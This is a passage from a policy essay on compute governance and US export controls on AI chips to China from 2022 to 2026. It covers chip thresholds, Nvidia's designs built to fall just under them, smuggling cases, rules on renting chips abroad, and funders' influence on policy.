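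Critics at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, worried more about the companies. Vipra and Myers West's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) described how scarce chips strengthen a handful of firms. New companies have to take computing credits from Amazon, Google or Microsoft or build on someone else's model. The cloud companies have already paid for their data centers, so they gain when the industry pursues ever larger models. Vipra and Myers West noted that people with very different goals were coming to focus on compute. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted chip sales limited to firms that could show they used AI safely and ethically. Others wanted export controls to reduce existential risk but, in AI Now's view, ignored more immediate harms. Vipra and Myers West preferred antitrust enforcement, limits on data collection and labor policy.

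Suleyman's idea shows why they were concerned. If a government relies on Nvidia to screen customers, Nvidia becomes a kind of regulator, and the government acquires an interest in keeping it dominant. Supporters of compute governance can answer that the concentration exists anyway and that officials may as well use it while it lasts. Some of them, like Belfield, wanted antitrust action too. If AI Now means that companies build large models mainly because it suits the owners of data centers, its argument is weaker, because the scaling experiments found real improvements from more compute, whoever profits from it. Competition authorities have since taken up the subject, and OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) covers recent merger investigations and the US Federal Trade Commission's review of partnerships between AI companies.

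Jeffrey Ding, who wrote about strategic assets with Dafoe and contributed to GovAI's 2021 list, later challenged the idea of a national lead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares three industrial revolutions and concludes that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first, and that spreading it takes a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically because its factories widely adopted new ways of making machines. On this view, Washington should worry less about who trains the best model and more about whether American hospitals and manufacturers know how to use a decent one.

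Ding's argument is a serious problem for anyone who justifies chip controls by long-run economic power. It is less of a problem for controls aimed at military uses or dangerous abilities, because a single laboratory can cause a disaster even if the technology never spreads. Chips also matter for diffusion, since millions of people using AI at work need far more inference than a laboratory does. A country short of chips may therefore have trouble spreading AI as well as inventing it.

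Researchers may have chosen compute because they could measure it. Heim called it probably the easiest input to estimate and recommended collecting more data on it. When a field's best data are about one input, most of the patterns people find will involve that input, and legislators will write rules in its units. The American and European thresholds fit this description fairly well. But some of the best evidence against fixed thresholds also came from the researchers who counted compute. Epoch AI's researchers needed those counts to measure how quickly the compute required for a given performance falls.

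### The funder's influence in Washington

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the funder's network drew officials' attention from existing harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the licensing rules its members favored would protect leading AI companies, some of which had personal or financial ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon said its fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policy goals.

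In December 2023 Politico reported that the think tank RAND had helped draft that year's executive order on AI, which contained the compute reporting rule. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its president was Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET.

The reporting shows that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the expertise that officials drew on, but not that it dictated the policy. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and the people it funded often disagreed with each other and with the government. Matheny had advised against broad controls on AI chips in 2019, and Anderljung had urged restraint in 2021, but Washington imposed the controls anyway. Funders usually influence policy earlier, through the questions they pay people to study. Open Philanthropy funded a lot of work on how to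 govern compute, and officials looking for ideas about AI in 2022 and 2023 found that work ready to use. The critics' main complaint, which the foundation's good intentions don't address, is that nobody had funded comparable work on other approaches.

### Pacing the frontier in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that it proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

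Each of the three steps depends on compute to some degree, though none is itself a limit on it. Evaluators inside a company depend on it least, because they can read the developer's own records instead of inferring anything from chips or electricity. They could also see how much of the computing goes into experiments and reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't.

Companies that want to coordinate on pace need a common measure of it. Training compute is the obvious candidate because developers can count it in advance, but limiting it would control pace only imprecisely. If the leading developers froze the size of their training runs, they would still gain from better methods each year. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain would preserve about 40% of the current pace, and a sixfold gain a little over half. The freeze would slow progress more if it also covered the compute for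 experiments, which researchers need to find better methods, and less if companies used the spare chips for longer reasoning on each answer. The companies would also need assurance that competition authorities wouldn't treat their agreement as a cartel.

Cooperation between governments is the most demanding use of the argument. Inspection schemes such as the one in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cover only the chips that a country declares, so the right test here is Barnett's, the absolute number of untracked chips. American export controls have made that test harder to pass. They gave Chinese buyers a reason to buy smuggled chips, and a company that declared such chips would incriminate itself or its suppliers. Before the United States and China could count each other's chips, they would probably have to agree to an amnesty for those that were smuggled.

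## Denying access to chips: the rules of October 2022 and what followed

Before October 2022, the US government had kept chips from particular Chinese companies and laboratories, but other buyers in China could get the best AI chips that Nvidia sold. On October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, restricted exports of those chips to all of China. The four years since are the best available test of the claim that a government can withhold compute.

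### What the rules restricted

A chip needed a license for China if it reached two limits at once. The limit on processing power was a score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, did 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored:

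312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit on the speed of links between chips was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed. Officials seem to have set both limits to cover that chip. They included link speed because a chip with slow links is much less useful for training large models, so a fast gaming card could stay on sale.

BIS also restricted the means of making chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that exporters needed a license to supply a Chinese fab with almost anything for making processors at 16 nm or below, or memory chips past similar limits. American citizens and companies needed a license to give such a fab any help, even if no American product was involved. BIS had previously used this power over people mainly against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, and it justified the new use by arguing that advanced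 chips could support such weapons. Within days, American toolmakers were pulling their engineers out of Chinese fabs.

The last part of the controls was a rule that gives the US government authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. It kept Chinese companies from simply ordering restricted chips from TSMC.

*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, lists the reasons BIS gave for the controls: faster military decisions, autonomous weapons, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and surveillance of citizens. These reasons do not include the worry of many AI governance researchers that somebody might build a system nobody could control.

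### A larger aim than the strategists had proposed

On September 16, three weeks before the rules came out, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan explained the thinking behind them in a speech. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for some technologies, including advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

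The October 2022 rules went further than most of the earlier advice. Only eighteen months before, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had asked for a lead of two generations. Matheny had opposed controls on AI chips in 2019 because he expected China to replace them. Khan's 2021 plan would have denied chips to the Chinese military, supercomputing centers and human-rights abusers but let ordinary companies keep buying them. The October rules required a license for sales to ordinary Chinese companies as well, including online retailers.

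The officials had a reasonable answer to Khan. A policy that lets civilians buy chips depends on knowing which buyers are civilian, and the Chinese government openly encourages companies to share technology with the military. American officials can't inspect data centers in China to see how the chips are being used. Khan's plan therefore required a method of detecting military use that nobody had, whereas a rule for the whole country required officials to know only whether the chips were going to China.

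Matheny's objection is harder to answer, because the controls did push Chinese buyers toward domestic chips. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead now implies accepting that, along with lost sales and some loss of influence later. Khan and Matheny were trying to preserve that influence.

The controls on equipment were much closer to the advice, but they came out in the wrong order. Washington restricted chips and American machines on the same day, before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict their own machines. Khan had advised against controlling an item unless every country that made it joined in. Allen and Goldston quote an American official who admitted at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

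### How far the strategists caused the rules

The best evidence for their influence is where people worked. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Sullivan's staff, had been a senior fellow at CSET. Buchanan went from CSET to the White House and helped put the controls in place. Matheny held a senior White House post on technology and national security from 2021, although he left to run RAND three months before the rules appeared. Khan worked on chip policy in the White House and the Commerce Department. Sullivan gave his speech at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had set up to continue the work of a commission he had led.

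Officials who had spent years working on the chip supply chain surely brought that knowledge with them, but it doesn't explain the decision to cut off a whole country, which CSET's publications had argued against.

Earlier American restrictions on Chinese technology companies had other motives and did not depend on a theory about training compute. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to the Chinese phone maker ZTE because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. President Trump reversed the ban within three months in exchange for a $1 billion fine. The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, citing violations of the Iran sanctions, while American officials were warning allies that its network equipment could be used for spying. It blacklisted SMIC in December 2020 over ties to the Chinese military.

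These earlier measures gave BIS most of the tools it used in 2022. The department had already used its authority over foreign-made goods to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it had adopted a presumption of denial for licenses to sell SMIC equipment for the newest nodes. The October rules applied similar methods to a whole country. Policy also influenced research, since Khan used the Huawei case in his studies to show that equipment was a chokepoint.

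The journal article traces the concern about chips further back, to a 2016 report by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, which warned that losing the lead in semiconductors would "severely compromise" national security. The report's concern was supercomputers, and it came out before OpenAI had published any estimates of training compute.

Nobody has published the internal drafts and memos that would show who proposed what, so causation remains unproven. Both parties were hostile to China's technology industry, which would most likely have led to more chip controls anyway. People from CSET probably influenced the form of the controls, especially the focus on AI chips and the links between them, and perhaps the timing. There is much less reason to think that fear of uncontrollable AI motivated the government.

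### Chips built to fit the limits

The US government notified Nvidia and its competitor AMD of the coming restrictions at the end of August 2022. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips, and in 2023 the H800, a similar version of the H100. A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so slowing the links was enough to make it legal to sell without one.

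| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licensed from January 2026 |

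The H800 was three times as powerful as the chip that officials had tried to keep out of China. BIS later concluded that these versions gave buyers "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to Allen and Goldston. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, and had reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s stockpiled before the rules took effect. The rules did not bar DeepSeek from buying either chip at the time, so its success did not prove, as some people thought, that denial had failed.

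BIS corrected the mistake on October 17, 2023, by dropping the link limit and relying on processing power. It added a measure of processing power per square millimeter so that companies couldn't get around the limit with many small chips. The new rules also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and required licenses for exports to more than 40 other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reported that the government was expected to update the rules at least once a year.

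Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of about 2,370 is just below one of the new limits, 2,400. This time the limit worked fairly well, as the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does, which often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model (inference). The rule was written to slow training, and it still allowed a chip that was good for inference, just before developers began using far more inference to improve their models' answers.

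Officials took a year to close a gap that Nvidia had found in weeks. They had to write rules for products that didn't exist yet, while Nvidia could read the rules before designing its next chip. With a numerical threshold, companies know exactly what they may sell, but they can also design chips to fall just under it.

### Allies, and a rule for the whole world

Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch licenses for advanced immersion machines followed in September. Chinese fabs therefore had almost a year after the American rules to buy foreign machines, and the Dutch rules still let them buy the older model, which they went on to do in large numbers. Allen and Goldston find that allies often lack an equivalent of the American blacklist or of the authority over foreign-made goods. They argue that this only partly explains why allies don't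 restrict more equipment, because the allies generally could if they were willing to.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to its blacklist. It also extended its authority to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any chip made with American tools. Practically every chip is made with such tools, so BIS was claiming control over nearly all foreign chipmaking machines, although it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) as an interim final rule, which let changes take effect before it had finished taking comments.

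By then officials were more concerned about chip exports to other countries than about exports to China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered both chips and model weights. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Most other countries were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved buyers. The rule was the most ambitious attempt yet to use the concentration of the supply chain, and it would have put the United States in charge of allocating AI chips to most of the world.

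The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, calling it too complicated and bad for relations with friendly countries. It had no replacement ready. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Nobody had ever enforced the rule, as that document noted, so denying chips worldwide remains untested.

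### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August it agreed to grant licenses in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the chip his administration had blocked that spring. BIS changed its rules in January 2026 to review such sales case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, buyers had to accept screening,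 an American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

The argument for these sales was the one Matheny had made in 2019. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American chips out of China helped Chinese competitors. But in 2026 China was already building its own AI chips and had strong reasons to continue, so a return to American chips would benefit Washington less than continued sales would have in 2019. Huang also stood to gain from the policy he recommended.

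BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, according to licensing records released by a House committee (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 37,000 such chips for three months, so the licenses covered enough for more than twenty such runs at once. Two of the buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

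None of those chips had shipped by May, mostly because Beijing didn't want them. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Beijing let in the first batches in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

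Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. Around that time, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Sales of $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 for each of those chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate of 600,000 is much too high.

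For most of 2026, then, China's own government did more to keep licensed American chips out than Washington did. The H200 episode shows that a country can value independence enough to refuse chips its companies want. It shows little about whether the United States can exclude China, because Washington had largely stopped trying to with that chip. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips are a better test of American willingness to do so. The administration never permitted their sale to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes, even though Nvidia had asked it to.

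### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling are rough. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to support almost any view of the controls. But even 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year if one developer had all of them in one place.

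The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 decision. In May, Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He may have meant diversion by Nvidia's direct customers, but the company was poorly placed to know where its chips ended up, because they pass through server makers and resellers before they reach a data center.

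Court cases show that chips are being smuggled, but not how many. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. In December, on the same day that Trump allowed H200 sales, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If a chip costs about $30,000, the Texas case involved some 5,000 chips, under 4% of CNAS's middle estimate for 2024 alone. Prosecutors may also catch the least careful smugglers first.

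Huawei also got chips from TSMC by ordering them through other companies. TSMC saw only a design and the name of a customer, and did not know the chips were for Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than two million dies this way, enough for about a million of Huawei's 910C chips. The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires fabs to check more carefully who is behind an order.

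The controls didn't prevent smuggling, but smuggled chips cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the maker's support. These drawbacks are serious for a company that needs tens of thousands of identical chips with fast links between them, but much less so for one that needs a few hundred.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can pay to use one in another country. Khan had recognized this in 2021, when he proposed that cloud companies vet their largest customers. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

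The October 2023 rules covered chips in other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules left unclear whether this included chips that a data center in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. Many of these imports were probably for Chinese customers, though the import figures don't distinguish them from imports meant for local use, American cloud companies or smuggling.

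Renting chips weakens a policy of denial, but it is also where a government could monitor their use most closely. The owner of a data center knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and can quickly cut them off, while no official has that control over a chip in Shenzhen. Some people who wanted to monitor AI development therefore preferred Chinese companies to rent chips under supervision. But this required someone to collect the information, and for years nobody made the owners do it.

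Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, became the best-known case. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, writes that it supplied Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asia and was suspected of diverting some chips to China itself. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on November 23, the day Huang's return became public.

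The week before, BIS had restricted remote access. Its rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if the owner starts renting them to such a company. Data centers already renting to these companies had 90 days to obtain a license. Chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses as well, unless the buyer is American.

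The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is a combined score of 12 million, about 750 H100s or H200s. At the efficiency developers usually achieve, that many chips can do about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take them about five months, and one the size of Grok 4's about sixty years. The rule is therefore well designed to keep Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented chips, but it does much less to prevent them from training the kind of efficient model that has kept them close to the frontier.

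The rule may not last in this form. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. It also noted in its press release (BIS 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication. Agencies don't usually disclaim their own rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

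### Short of compute, and close behind

Chinese developers themselves supply the best evidence that the controls hurt. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said the next month that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Chinese executives may exaggerate the shortage to win support from Beijing, but they also have investors to reassure, and Chinese companies have paid smugglers' prices for chips and rented capacity in Malaysia, which they wouldn't do if they had enough chips.

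In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%. The data covered only a small part of the world's total. If the real ratio was about five to one, the simple model in which methods and compute together grow 15-fold a year would put Chinese developers about seven months behind. The best open models are Chinese, and most estimates put the lag of open models at four to eight months.

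The agreement is partly luck, as the model ignores distillation and the uneven distribution of chips among companies. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers' success is compatible with their shortage of chips, since a rival with a fifth of the compute in a field that moves this fast should be expected to trail by months. People often argue as if the two were contradictory, citing DeepSeek to prove that the controls failed or DeepSeek's complaints to prove that they worked.

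A lead of a few months might be valuable in a military crisis, but the chip shortage probably matters more for how widely China can use AI. A seven-month-old model is still useful, but running it for hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, and more efficient training can't make up for a lack of them.

### Who decides to exclude

Export controls have costs for the country that imposes them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive answered that revenue would not fall because other customers were waiting for every chip the company could make. She is probably right while chips are this scarce, so denying them to China costs the United States unusually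 little. That cost will rise if supply catches up with demand.

China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures after the November rule, just as its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was about to expire. The US government has to weigh each new chip restriction against the supplies China can cut off, and a president who wants a trade deal may strike that balance differently from Congress.

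Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on excludability because whoever holds a physical chip can keep others from using it. That is true of a chip in a locked building, but excluding a whole country has been harder. Over the last four years, American controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers and, as far as anyone can tell from outside, have kept them from assembling the very largest clusters. The controls haven't kept them from getting chips in quantities that matter, and whether a given chip was available depended less on its physical properties than on who was influencing the president at the time. In 2025, the US government blocked the H20, released it, and then approved a much better chip.

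Congress has tried to take some of that discretion away. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026, leaders of both parties agreed to put three bills into the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft as a permanent ban. It would also restrict remote access by law, which would settle the question of authority. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on equipment, but its final version replaces a ban on servicing machines already in China with a license requirement. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that week Nvidia announced that it would require cloud customers outside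 the United States to use its own tracking software.
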